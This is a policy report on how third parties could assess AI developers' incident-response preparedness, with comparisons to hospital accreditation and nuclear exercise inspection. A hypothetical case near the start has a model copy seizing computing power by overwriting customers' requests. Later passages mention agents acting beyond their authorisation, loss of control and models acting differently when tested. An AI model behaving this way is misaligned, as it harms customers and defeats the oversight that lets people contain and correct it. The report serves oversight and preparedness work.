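# Third-party assessment of AI developers' incident-response preparedness

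## What incident-response preparedness is and how outsiders can assess it

Incident-response preparedness consists of the plans, people, tools and authority to act that an organisation has ready before something goes badly wrong, and enough practice to use them under pressure. This report covers frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An incident is an event in which such a company's model, systems or security fail in a way that causes or threatens serious harm. Incident response means detecting, analysing, containing, reporting and recovering from that event.

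Outside bodies already judge the emergency readiness of hospitals, nuclear plants and banks. An assessor is a person or body that examines an organisation from outside and reports a judgement. Whether an assessor could do the same at an AI developer depends on what there is to examine, which is easiest to see by following one incident response from start to finish.

### The phases of a response

The usual reference for incident-response preparedness is cybersecurity guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, SP 800-61 Revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, understanding risks and running safeguards, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the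 response.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company goes through these phases. The company's language model has been on sale for a week. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 per cent of requests get answers unrelated to the question, and by three o'clock the share has risen to about 30 per cent. The company does not yet know that the cause is one running copy of the model, which a user has set to work on a universal antiviral. That copy is taking computing power from the other copies by replacing customers' requests with pieces of its own task.

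Detection starts when customers mark answers as unsatisfactory or large clients complain to the round-the-clock security team. Monitoring always turns up far more odd events than staff can investigate, so Nelson and colleagues want them to declare an incident when events meet criteria the company wrote beforehand. In this case, the system applies one criterion automatically and cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers once unsatisfactory answers pass 3 per cent.

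The next step is analysis. The team reads the traffic that still arrives, notices that the strange requests all concern biological data, and checks with a few customers, who never sent them. By five o'clock the team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. This is only half right, because later tests show that the model itself was responsible. Nelson and colleagues consider judging the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of the job, because a superficial analysis can leave the same problem undetected on other machines.

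Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. With the chief executive and the head of security asleep, the team leader consults the playbook, which lists written steps for such situations, and orders an emergency shutdown without waiting for further authorisation. At the same time, the team reports the incident to its contacts in government and at the firms that supply its computing power. In an ordinary cyber incident, staff would next remove the cause, restore systems from clean copies, check them, and declare the incident over. They would then write an after-action report on what went wrong and what the company will correct, by whom and when. The company in the example withdraws the model permanently instead of restoring service.

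Before one o'clock, the company had already settled most of what went right that night: the threshold, the list of essential customers, the night shift, the playbook, the team leader's authority and the phone numbers. These arrangements were its preparedness. Nelson and colleagues also separate preparedness from response, describing Govern, Identify and Protect as "not part of the incident response itself". NIST's 2012 guidance treated preparation as one stage in a cycle, when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The separation helps an assessor, who can examine preparation on any working day without waiting for an incident.

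### Four kinds of incident at an AI developer

Much of a normal incident-response plan assumes either an intruder or an ordinary IT outage, in which something stops working, customers notice within minutes, and the task is to restore service. Such a plan can miss the misuse of an AI system that is working normally. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) note that a software weakness may let an attacker compromise the AI system itself ("effect-on-model"), while a dangerous capability may let an attacker use a working system against someone else ("effect-on-world"). They argue that developers need response plans for dangerous capabilities in addition to their plans for security flaws.

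Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If the weights are stolen, the service continues as before and customers notice nothing. Backups don't help, because the developer still has its own copy. The developer also can't restrict the thief's copy, because the measures that O'Brien and colleagues propose for limiting a model's use work only while the developer controls access to it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a theft could also seriously weaken the government's ability to respond. The developer's response is therefore largely limited to detecting the theft quickly and telling the right people.

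**Misuse of a released model.** In these incidents, the model does what the user asks, but the user intends harm. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues examine, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The victims may not be customers, so the company may never receive complaints. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the developer learns from journalists that its model has been powering a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Containing the misuse then means deliberately degrading a service that many honest users depend on, and someone must already have decided which of them, such as emergency services, will keep access.

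**An agent acting outside its authorisation.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When an agent oversteps, the company's own product is causing the incident, and it may keep acting while people investigate. The legal definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues quote includes violations of security policy, so it probably covers this. But every example they list begins with an attacker, and the night team in the antiviral case was also quick to assume one. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real incidents of this kind in the summer of 2026. In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system operates outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain that control. A containment plan is a protocol, written in advance, for restricting or shutting down such a model.

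An incident can begin when someone discovers that a model already in public use has a dangerous capability that tests before release missed. It may not have caused any harm yet. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect such discoveries: the tests are immature, the range of uses is enormous, a model might behave differently when it can infer that it is being tested, and developers keep improving models after release. Recovering from an outage means restoring the last good state, but here that state contains the fault, and rival companies' models may contain it too.

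### Early proposals

The idea that AI developers should keep response plans for such events is recent. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity. They urged developers to set up dedicated teams and to warn customers in advance that access might be restricted. In February 2024, Ee and colleagues from the same think tank asked NIST to recommend that developers of the most capable models have response plans with thresholds that trigger a response. They also wanted developers to share the plans with government agencies, and said regular rehearsal could improve readiness.

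That July, Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US government could detect and handle an AI emergency. They noted that the National Preparedness Report did not mention AI. Their ten recommendations included emergency drills, regular interviews with developers' employees, and auditors stationed inside AI companies, as inspectors are at nuclear plants. All three works rely on older fields and invented scenarios, which was reasonable when there was little other evidence, but they did not establish how ready any actual developer was.

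### Audit, certification and accreditation

Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations evaluate their response programmes periodically, for example through self-assessments, third-party assessments or independent audits. People use these terms loosely, but the differences between them affect how much a verdict is worth. An audit is an assessment that checks claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence the assessor has gathered or tested. An expert who reads a company's plan and comments on it has assessed it but not audited it.

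Certification comes at the end of such a process. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO only writes standards. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, which raises the question of who assesses those bodies.

In standards work, accreditation bodies approve certification bodies, which in turn judge companies. The formal definition of accreditation, quoted in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, concerns a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific assessment tasks. ANAB, an accreditation body based in the United States, has accredited more than 2,500 organisations in about 80 countries. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the accreditation bodies. It took over the roles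 of two older international organisations on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Accreditation is generally optional, and ISO points out that a certification body without it may still be reputable. A reader who sees the word "certified" therefore needs to ask which standard it refers to and who, if anyone, approved the certifier.

In health care, "accreditation" applies to the hospital itself, which an outside organisation accredits after inspecting it. An accredited hospital is therefore like a certified company in the standards system, where accreditation means that another body has vetted the certification body. For AI, Ee and colleagues wanted a similar check on assessors, with a separate authority, such as an audit oversight board, holding them to account and setting rules on conflicts of interest. They also thought that outside scrutiny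 would fail without enough access, independence, expertise and resources.

### What an assessor can ask

An assessor can ask whether a developer's incident-response plan would work if staff carried it out as written. Auditors of company accounts ask the same question about financial controls and call this property design effectiveness. According to Open Exam Prep's *Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accounting students, the usual evidence for it is policies, descriptions of controls and system settings.

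An assessor can learn a lot from careful reading. In the antiviral case, for example, people see only about a tenth of the unrelated answers (software receives the rest), and only those can draw a complaint. So when 15 per cent of answers are wrong, complaints about them reach at most 1.5 per cent of all answers. If the 3 per cent limit counts complaints against all answers, and other complaints are negligible, the limit is reached only when 30 per cent of answers are wrong, about two hours after the trouble began. An assessor could work this out on paper before any incident.

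Staff may not follow a plan, even if it is sound. Operating effectiveness is whether staff carried out a control over a period. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, told auditors in a 2006 standard, since amended, to check whether the control operated as designed and whether the person performing it had the necessary authority and qualifications. At an AI developer, the assessor would sample alert logs and staff rotas, and would check that the night team leader could order a shutdown. Following one alert through the system from beginning to end is useful but proves little about the rest of the year, as Open Exam Prep notes of the same technique in accounting.

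Incident-response plans are used less often than most financial controls. A company approves payments every day, which leaves records an assessor can sample, but it may go years without a serious incident. The routine parts of preparedness, such as monitoring, staffing, training and backups, also leave plenty of evidence, but the emergency parts leave almost none, so the assessor has to check whether the plan works in an exercise, which is a rehearsal of the response. For incident response, Nelson and colleagues give higher priority to improvements drawn from tests and exercises than to those drawn from evaluations.

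Exercises vary widely in what they can show. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides them into discussion-based and operations-based exercises. Seminars, workshops and games are discussion-based and mainly serve to teach people a plan, write one or explore choices. The four types below matter most to an assessor.

| Exercise | What participants do | What an assessor can learn |
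|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented emergency with a facilitator, who may introduce new problems as it unfolds | Whether staff know the plan and agree on who decides |
| Drill | Perform a single function, such as an evacuation | Whether that function works as designed |
| Functional exercise | Run the response in real time, usually with simulated movement of people and equipment | Whether decisions and communication hold up under pressure |
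| Full-scale exercise | Mobilise real people and equipment, often across several organisations | Whether the whole response works together |

According to UK government guidance, tabletop exercises typically take hours, not days, and need relatively little preparation. They are an obvious place to start, but a developer that says it "runs exercises" may run only tabletops. In a tabletop, the night team leader can explain that she would shut the model down, but only a drill can show whether the shutdown works and how long it takes.

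FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), also covers how to evaluate exercises. In a functional exercise, evaluators watch what people do and compare it with existing plans and procedures. Every type of exercise in the doctrine, even a seminar, can end in an after-action report with an improvement plan. These documents may be as useful to an assessor as the exercise itself, because they list the weaknesses the company found, and the assessor can return a year later to check whether the company fixed them.

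## Hospital accreditation and emergency management

Hospitals in the United States let outsiders examine their disaster plans largely because their income depends on it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. A state agency can inspect a hospital against those conditions on the federal government's behalf. Alternatively, the hospital can be accredited by a private body that the government has approved, which gives it "deemed status", meaning the government treats it as meeting the conditions.

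Most US hospitals choose private accreditation over state review. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 had been reviewed by state agencies. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, had approved 2,847 of the accredited hospitals, according to *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins). A hospital that dislikes the Joint Commission's standards can go to another accreditor or to the state, but it must be inspected by one of them to receive Medicare payments.

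One of Medicare's conditions, section 482.15 of the federal regulations, requires a hospital to have an emergency plan based on a written risk assessment, along with policies, a communication plan, and a programme of training and testing. The hospital must review all of these at least every two years. It must also take an "all-hazards" approach, which means preparing for a broad range of emergencies instead of a few particular disasters.

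Joint Commission inspectors, called surveyors, arrive unannounced. According to the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, they come no earlier than 7:45 on the first morning and don't start until staff have verified their identity. They interview staff and patients in private, read documents and watch staff provide care. Every hospital survey includes a specialist in fire and building safety, who usually also runs a separate session on emergency management.

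### From the rule to the surveyor's question

Like the company in the antiviral case, a hospital needs someone with the authority to act when its chief executive is asleep or unreachable. The Medicare rule requires the hospital's emergency plan to address "continuity of operations, including delegations of authority and succession plans".

The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, which matches each Medicare requirement to the accreditor's own standards, pairs this phrase mainly with standard EM.13.01.01. The standard requires, in general terms, that the hospital have a continuity of operations plan. Surveyors score the specific items under it, called "elements of performance". One requires a written order of succession that identifies who takes over a leadership role when its holder can't perform it. Another requires a written delegation that gives named roles or people the legal authority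 to act for the hospital, for stated purposes and within stated limits.

The surveyor checks that the written plan contains both, and asks leaders whether the plan refers to roles instead of staff names, since names go out of date. The surveyor then asks someone who would fill one of the roles to describe it. This last test takes little effort and is probably the most informative of the three, because a plan can assign the safety officer's job to the emergency department's charge nurse without anyone having told the nurse. Surveyors can also visit at night or at weekends, although the Joint Commission does not do so routinely.

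### Hazards, exercises and supplies

A hazard vulnerability analysis is a hospital's written ranking of possible emergencies by how likely each is and how badly it would disrupt care. Standard EM.11.01.01 requires it to cover natural hazards such as floods, human-caused hazards such as bomb threats and cyberattacks, technological failures, hazardous materials, and emerging infectious diseases. The hospital must also use a risk assessment of the surrounding community, which a local emergency agency may already have written. The rest of the programme, including what staff learn in training and which disasters they rehearse, depends on this ranking.

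Surveyors verify that the analysis exists, that it covers both the hospital and the community, and that the hospital's policies address the hazards in it. However, the Joint Commission does not expect them to judge whether the hospital identified the right risks. They may take its location into account, so they would presumably notice if a Gulf coast hospital left out hurricanes, but they could easily miss a less obvious omission. In its newsletter *Emergency Management Leader* (2024), the Joint Commission warned hospitals against "rubber-stamping" the analysis.

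The exercise requirement is easier to check. Under the 2023 version of the emergency management chapter (EM.09.01.01 to EM.17.01.01), a hospital must hold two exercises a year. AFT's *Summary of The Joint Commission's Emergency Management Standards* (2023), written by a trade union for its members, gives the details. At least one exercise must be operations-based, either a full-scale exercise with the community or, if that isn't possible, a functional exercise inside the hospital. The other can be a tabletop, a seminar or a workshop. Exercises should try to push the response procedures to their limits, and hospitals should base them on likely emergencies and on weaknesses identified in earlier after-action reports.

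Even so, the Joint Commission acknowledged in 2024 that many organisations fail to hold the required number of exercises. This requirement is about as simple as one can be, and hospitals know that a surveyor will ask about it.

A hospital that has been through a real, documented emergency may skip its next annual operations-based exercise. This seems reasonable, since a flood tests staff harder than a rehearsal does. But it tests only the parts of the plan that the hospital used, and a hospital that handled a flood well might still be unable to evacuate its top floor in a fire.

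After each exercise or real emergency, the hospital writes an after-action report. A committee from several departments reviews it and sends recommended changes to senior leaders. At least every two years, the hospital must update the hazard analysis, the emergency plan and the testing programme to reflect what it has learned.

These reports are also the main evidence in the emergency management session, which the Joint Commission divides into four parts. In the first, staff describe any real emergencies since the last survey, how the hospital had ranked those hazards beforehand, and what protection was in place. The next three cover exercises, training, and what staff recommended to senior leaders and what resulted. The first part partly makes up for the surveyors' restraint over the hazard analysis. If a burst pipe closed two wards last winter and the analysis had ranked flooding near the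 bottom, the surveyor has good reason to ask how carefully the hospital ranked its hazards.

During this session, surveyors rely mostly on the hospital's records and what staff can explain, and they do not watch an exercise. They may also ask staff to demonstrate some things, such as the system for tracking patients and colleagues in an emergency. In the terms used for financial controls, surveyors learn a good deal about design effectiveness, but their evidence of operating effectiveness comes mostly from the hospital's own reports. The newsletter advises hospitals to prepare for the session by keeping the documents in one place, choosing the participants in advance and naming a backup for each.

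The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, include a written plan for sustaining the hospital's needs for up to 96 hours, based on calculations of what it currently consumes. This is the best-known number in the standards, but it is easy to misread. Under the accompanying notes, a hospital does not have to stay fully functional or stockpile supplies for that long. If the power fails, for instance, the plan should establish how much generator fuel is on hand, how long it will last and what happens next. A hospital with 40 hours of fuel could presumably comply if it had calculated how long the fuel would last and decided what to cancel, ration or move before the generators stopped.

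The accreditor's own summary, the Joint Commission's *Emergency Readiness*, is less precise. It lists self-sufficiency for up to 96 hours among the capabilities hospitals must have. Someone who read only the summary would think accredited hospitals had four days of supplies, when surveyors have only confirmed that they have a plan.

### The 2026 rewrite

At the start of 2026, the Joint Commission replaced its whole hospital manual to bring it closer to Medicare's conditions. According to slides from a Joint Commission webinar, medical equipment standards without a match in the Medicare conditions became National Performance Goals. The Joint Commission seems to have treated the emergency standards the same way. Hazard analysis, continuity of operations, exercises and programme evaluation keep their EM numbers. Oversight by senior leaders, disaster recovery and the 96-hour plan now appear under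 Goal 3, on emergency management. Goal 3 also requires at least one exercise a year at each freestanding outpatient building, unless the building takes part in the hospital's own exercises.

Surveyors still check both sets of requirements, so little may have changed for an accredited hospital. But the new layout makes it easier for an outsider to see which requirements come from the government and which the accreditor has added. For example, a state agency inspecting against Medicare's conditions would have no reason to ask about the 96-hour plan.

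### Whether accreditation predicts results

Inspection is worthwhile only if it makes hospitals perform better. The best-known test is a 2018 *BMJ* study by Lam and colleagues, which used the records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients over 65 to compare patients at accredited hospitals with those at hospitals that state agencies had surveyed. Crist reported for Reuters Health that death rates did not differ between the two groups and that accredited hospitals had only slightly lower readmission rates. The researchers also found no advantage for Joint Commission hospitals over those with other accreditors.

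Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, found this worrying. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, so people expect them to have better outcomes (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). He thought the country had put a great deal of faith and money into accreditation for little visible effect.

The study compared hospitals inspected by state agencies with hospitals inspected by private accreditors, and both kinds of inspector apply the same Medicare conditions. Because both groups had been inspected, the study can't show that inspection is useless. Hospitals also choose which route to take, and those that choose accreditation may differ in ways that researchers can't fully adjust for. Deaths and readmissions among older patients in an ordinary year are weak evidence about how a hospital would handle an earthquake.

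In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column giving his personal views, Pellegrini (2019) replied in defense of accreditation. He cited a count of 170 studies, of which 135 were positive, 22 neutral, 9 mixed and 4 negative. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally, so it doesn't settle much. His better argument is that accreditation won't improve every aspect of care, so researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. For the emergency standards, that would mean measuring how hospitals perform in emergencies, which neither the *BMJ* study nor a tally of research on routine care can do.

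Other evidence is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review published in 2021, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five found none, and no study found a negative overall effect. The studies linking accreditation to lower mortality came from only two programmes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. Some of them compared hospitals by how well they complied with the standards, and found significantly lower mortality where compliance was high. These comparisons are more relevant to users of assessments because they concern the detailed results and not just whether a hospital passed. However, a well-managed hospital is likely to be good both at treating patients and at satisfying surveyors, so compliance may not have caused the lower mortality.

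Researchers have also scored emergency preparedness directly. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* reports that, over repeated evaluations, the average score of hospitals far from other medical facilities rose from 79.5 at the first evaluation to 93.3 at the fifth. Hospitals near other facilities rose from 92.3 to 95.8. Repeated evaluation may have made the remote hospitals better prepared, or it may have taught them what the evaluators were looking for. Comparing the scores with performance in real disasters would help separate these explanations, but such research is hard to find.

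A hospital can also score well despite a serious gap. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* describes a system that sorts items into three levels of importance. Each item is worth 0.57 per cent of the total at the top level, 0.17 per cent at the middle level and 0.05 per cent at the lowest. A hospital could therefore fail one of the most important items completely and still score above 99 per cent. That score would be badly misleading if the missing item were the authority to order an evacuation.

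The evidence that the standards work consists of testimonials rather than systematic studies. In Healthcare Facilities Today's *The Joint Commission Issues Updated Emergency Management Requirements*, John Maurer, an engineer at the Joint Commission, said that organisations hit by floods, power failures and cyberattacks had credited its standards with preparing them. The accreditor's newsletter describes one such case at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, where a large water main broke between two floors in December 2019 and released about 100,000 gallons. Staff moved 185 patients to other parts of the building, and no patient was harmed.

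Preparation clearly helped at Grady. Flooding had consistently been among the top ten risks in its hazard analysis, and after earlier floods the hospital had installed wiring that let staff turn hallways and a rehabilitation gym into wards. Lori Wood, who ran emergency management there, also found weaknesses. Executives and managers needed more training in how to command an incident, and recovery took six months, whereas exercises typically stop once the immediate response is over. But the current emergency chapter did not yet exist, and this is one success that the accreditor chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many accredited hospitals did badly in a flood.

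Government officials can still investigate complaints at a hospital with deemed status, which gives them another way to check the accreditor. The Joint Commission has its surveyors read the results of these investigations before a visit. If officials find a serious deficiency shortly after a clean accreditation survey, and it probably existed at the time, this suggests that the accreditor missed it. Without such checks, an accreditor could miss problems for years and nobody would notice.

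### What carries over to AI developers

Several of the surveyors' methods would work at an AI company with little change. An assessor could ask whoever is on call what they are allowed to shut down and whether they would need to wake anyone first. After an incident, the assessor could check where the developer's hazard analysis had ranked that kind of event and what the developer had prepared for it. The 96-hour plan is also useful because the hospital must calculate how long it can last and decide what to do afterwards. A developer could do the same for essential customers who would lose access if it withdrew a model.

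The financial incentive is harder to copy. Frontier AI developers do not depend on a single public payer that can require inspections, so an assessor would need the company's consent or a new law to get access.

Hospitals can also rely on each other for help. The Medicare rule requires them to arrange in advance for other hospitals to take their patients. Grady moved 30 long-stay patients to a rented wing elsewhere for about six months, and North Carolina sent it mobile emergency rooms. Rival AI developers might serve some of each other's customers during an outage, but they couldn't recover stolen weights or get inside another company's systems to stop its agent.

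Hospitals and AI developers differ most in the hazards they face. Thousands of hospitals face similar fires, floods, power cuts and epidemics, and accreditors use that experience to revise their standards. When the Joint Commission revised its emergency chapter for outpatient clinics in 2024, it added requirements on communication and staff support because of feedback from the pandemic. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they have had few serious incidents to learn from. Their models also change quickly, so past incidents may be a poor guide to future ones.

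This matters most for the hazard analysis. The Joint Commission does not ask surveyors to judge a hospital's list of risks, which does little harm because most of the risks are already known from geography and history. At an AI developer, the list may be the weakest part of the plan. The night team in the antiviral case was well prepared in other ways, but nobody had thought to suspect the model. An assessor who only checked for procedures covering every hazard on the list would have passed the company.

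## Nuclear power plants and graded emergency exercises

Every two years, staff at each US nuclear power plant must act out their response to a serious accident while government inspectors watch. The operators work in a simulator, but the staff make real decisions, and the inspectors record those decisions and how long they take. Hospital surveyors, by contrast, mostly read about exercises afterwards.

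The system grew out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, responded by putting the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, plant owners complained that the stricter rules distracted them from significant safety issues, and by the mid-1990s Congress was demanding more objective criteria. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) says people viewed the agency's old method of rating plants as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency.

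Its replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in 2000 and combines inspections with numerical indicators. Emergency preparedness is one of the seven areas it covers. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

### Who judges whom

The NRC evaluates the plant's staff, while FEMA evaluates the state and local responders who would warn, shelter or evacuate people living nearby. FEMA describes its responsibilities as covering only activities outside the plant boundary. Its evaluators check, for example, whether local agencies can alert the public in time and whether they have identified residents who would need help to leave.

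The NRC and FEMA watch the same exercise, and their evaluations meet where the plant contacts the authorities. If an NRC inspector sees a county official make a mistake that affects the plant's response, the inspector reports the mistake to FEMA. The NRC accepts FEMA's findings without questioning them when it decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the public would be protected.

A developer responding to an AI incident may likewise need a government agency or a computing supplier to act. An assessor who watched only the developer would see it send a warning but would not learn whether anyone who received the warning knew what to do.

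### A graded exercise from start to finish

The plant's staff write the scenario. About 45 days before the exercise, they review it with FEMA and the NRC inspectors under the NRC procedure *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026). The inspectors check that the scenario gives each team something to do and that the physics makes sense. A simulated radiation leak must not begin before the failure that causes it, and readings in the surrounding area should rise only once the simulated wind has carried the plume there. The scenario should also be reasonably different from those the plant used in the past two years. The NRC keeps it out of public files until the exercise is over.

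On the day of the exercise, the control room crew sees abnormal readings on simulated instruments. Controllers run the exercise and give the players information only after they have taken the steps needed to get it. Inspectors sit in the control room and in the emergency centres that take over from it as the accident develops. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), in force since July, warns inspectors against lingering where an important decision is about to be made, because this would tip off the players.

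Inspectors concentrate on a few decisions. The crew must first classify the emergency by comparing the plant's condition with written criteria and declaring a level, such as an Alert or the much more serious General Emergency. The plant then has 15 minutes from the declaration to notify the state and local organisations named in its plan, which must receive at least the emergency level in that time. If a call fails because the plant let its phone list go out of date, the NRC treats this as a failure to comply.

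The plant must also recommend how to protect the public. Its first recommendation may be a default, such as taking protective measures in a keyhole-shaped area around the plant and two to five miles downwind. Staff refine it after estimating the radiation dose.

Inspectors judge classifications and notifications by the information the players had at the time, which is fairer than judging by the outcome. The night team's mistaken diagnosis in the antiviral case, for example, may have been reasonable given the evidence the team had. To score it as nuclear inspectors would, an assessor would need a written scale of emergencies, with criteria that the team could have checked during the night.

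Each emergency centre must also be ready to take over within the time set in the plan, counted from the emergency declaration. Some actions have to be simulated because nobody can operate a running reactor's equipment for practice. Repair workers don't have to put on protective suits if they can show where the suits are and how to wear them. A worker who needs a respirator but isn't clean-shaven must demonstrate how and when he would shave.

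After the exercise, plant staff grade their own performance. Inspectors may not reveal any weakness they noticed until senior managers have reviewed the staff's conclusions, even if the staff have already found the same problem. The inspectors then compare their findings with the staff's. Under NRC guidance from 2021, a weakness counts against the plant if its staff missed it, but not if they caught it and recorded it for correction. Prompting can also count against the plant, because a controller's hint may hide a weakness that the staff needed to see.

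Withholding comments until the plant has reviewed its own performance is probably the best idea in the procedure, because inspectors grade one exercise every two years and the plant has to notice its own mistakes the rest of the time. An assessor at an AI developer could do the same with almost no extra effort by withholding all comments until the company had finished its after-action report.

The NRC grades its findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Its *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) has one flow chart for plants that failed to critique their own performance properly and another for plants that failed to correct a known weakness. In November 2013, inspectors at an exercise at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas found that the plant had not dealt with a previously identified error in its software for estimating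 radiation doses beyond the site. The agency issued a white finding the following July, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Safety Finding to Wolf Creek Nuclear Plant* (2014).

Federal rules require plants to correct every weakness they identify in a critique, and inspectors look for repeats at the next exercise. Inspectors review the full history of a problem to judge whether the correction worked, because a weakness can recur once even after an effective correction, and a well-drilled team can perform well once even if the correction failed.

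The NRC can ask for a remedial exercise without waiting two years if the scenario leaked, the exercise did not test the key skills, or the staff did so badly that inspectors cannot conclude they still have those skills.

The public may not learn right away that an exercise was inadequate. FEMA holds a public meeting, where an NRC inspector can announce that the exercise was adequate. If it was not, the suggested statement is that the team "was unable to conclude its review of the exercise at this time". The procedure gives the same wording for an unfinished review, so residents have to wait for the official inspection report to know which case applies.

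All this takes 80 to 85 hours of inspection, plus 10 to 12 for reviewing the scenario. This is modest for an assessment of several teams working at once, but it excludes the much larger effort by the plant and the local agencies.

### Turning performance into a number

The most important emergency indicator is called Drill/Exercise Performance. The NRC's *Drill Evaluation* (2002) explains that it measures the three activities described above: classification, notification and protective recommendations. Each occasion that calls for one of them is an opportunity, and the indicator is a simple share:

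**indicator = opportunities handled accurately and on time ÷ all opportunities**

The scoring rules are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) and its later revisions, which the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, developed with NRC staff. Plants score themselves and inspectors check the scores. The rules quoted in NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency Following a Retraction* (2019) require plants to include graded exercises and real emergency declarations, so they can't leave out the ones that went badly.

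The NRC then compares each indicator with fixed thresholds. A green result brings no extra oversight, a white one may bring some, and a yellow one triggers specific action by the agency.

The following two plants are invented, but they show what the share can hide.

| Accurate and on time | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Notifications | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
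| Protective recommendations | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Total | 55 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Indicator | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Plant A makes occasional mistakes of every kind. Plant B makes mistakes only when it tells the authorities how to protect people, but that advice is wrong or late five times out of twelve. I would much rather live near Plant A, but the indicator gives both plants the same score.

A plant's score also depends on what counts as a mistake. In 2018, NEI objected that a single wrong entry on the notification form counted as a miss, even if the error would not have affected any decision about protecting the public. Suppose two of Plant A's three failed notifications were of this kind. If they counted as successes, its score would rise to 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent, with no change in its performance.

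Another indicator tracks whether emergency staff take part in drills. A third measured the reliability of warning sirens until plants began replacing them with the national system that sends alerts to phones and broadcasters. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Frequently Asked Question 22-01* (2022) contains a proposed substitute based on equipment, and the NRC's *FAQ Incorporated in NEI 99-02 Revision 8* lists it among the changes in the current guideline.

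The substitute counts how many times in a quarter a failure of a main emergency centre or essential equipment leaves the plant unable to perform a key emergency function for more than 168 hours (seven days) with no workaround. One such failure turns the indicator white, and three turn it yellow. The proposal bases these limits on professional judgment. Three six-day breakdowns at a centre would score zero, while a single eight-day failure would turn the indicator white. The indicator therefore detects prolonged neglect but gives little information about whether the centre would be working at a particular time.

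Between 2015 and 2024, no emergency preparedness indicator left green at any plant in the country. Every indicator that did concerned disturbances in the running of a reactor. The plants may be very good at emergency preparedness after decades of practice. But a measure that every plant passes for a decade can't be used to identify the weaker ones, and the public would learn little from an AI developer's perfect score on a similar measure until somebody had failed it.

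### The industry's private inspector

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced people from other plants to review how a plant is run. INPO keeps its reviews and ratings confidential, but the ratings still matter to the plants because they have affected insurance and drawn chief executives' attention.

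There is a good case for the secrecy. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that a procedure doesn't work if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or an enforcement case. Reviewers from other plants know where to look, and they can be blunt with a colleague when neither company has to defend itself in public. A poor rating can embarrass an executive in front of the people whose opinions he values most. Nuclear companies also have a strong reason to police each other, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

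But residents can't see how the reviewers rated their local plant, and outside researchers can't check whether poorly rated plants later had more trouble. Some INPO data are public. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the trade association NEI, uses them to argue that every INPO and NRC indicator improved over twenty years. This is useful for judging the industry as a whole, but not for judging a particular plant.

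The public can accept this arrangement more easily because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes reports. The two bodies have an agreement on how to behave when both observe an exercise. The NRC plans to review the agreement after a wider assessment due in December 2028. A confidential group of AI developers with no such regulator would get the same candour, but everyone else would have to rely on the group's own account of the results.

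### Rehearsed accidents

An obvious objection to graded exercises is that the plant knows the date, writes the accident scenario and can practise beforehand. Some of this is hard to avoid, because state and local agencies have to agree in advance which facilities and people will take part, and a surprise evacuation drill could be mistaken for a real emergency.

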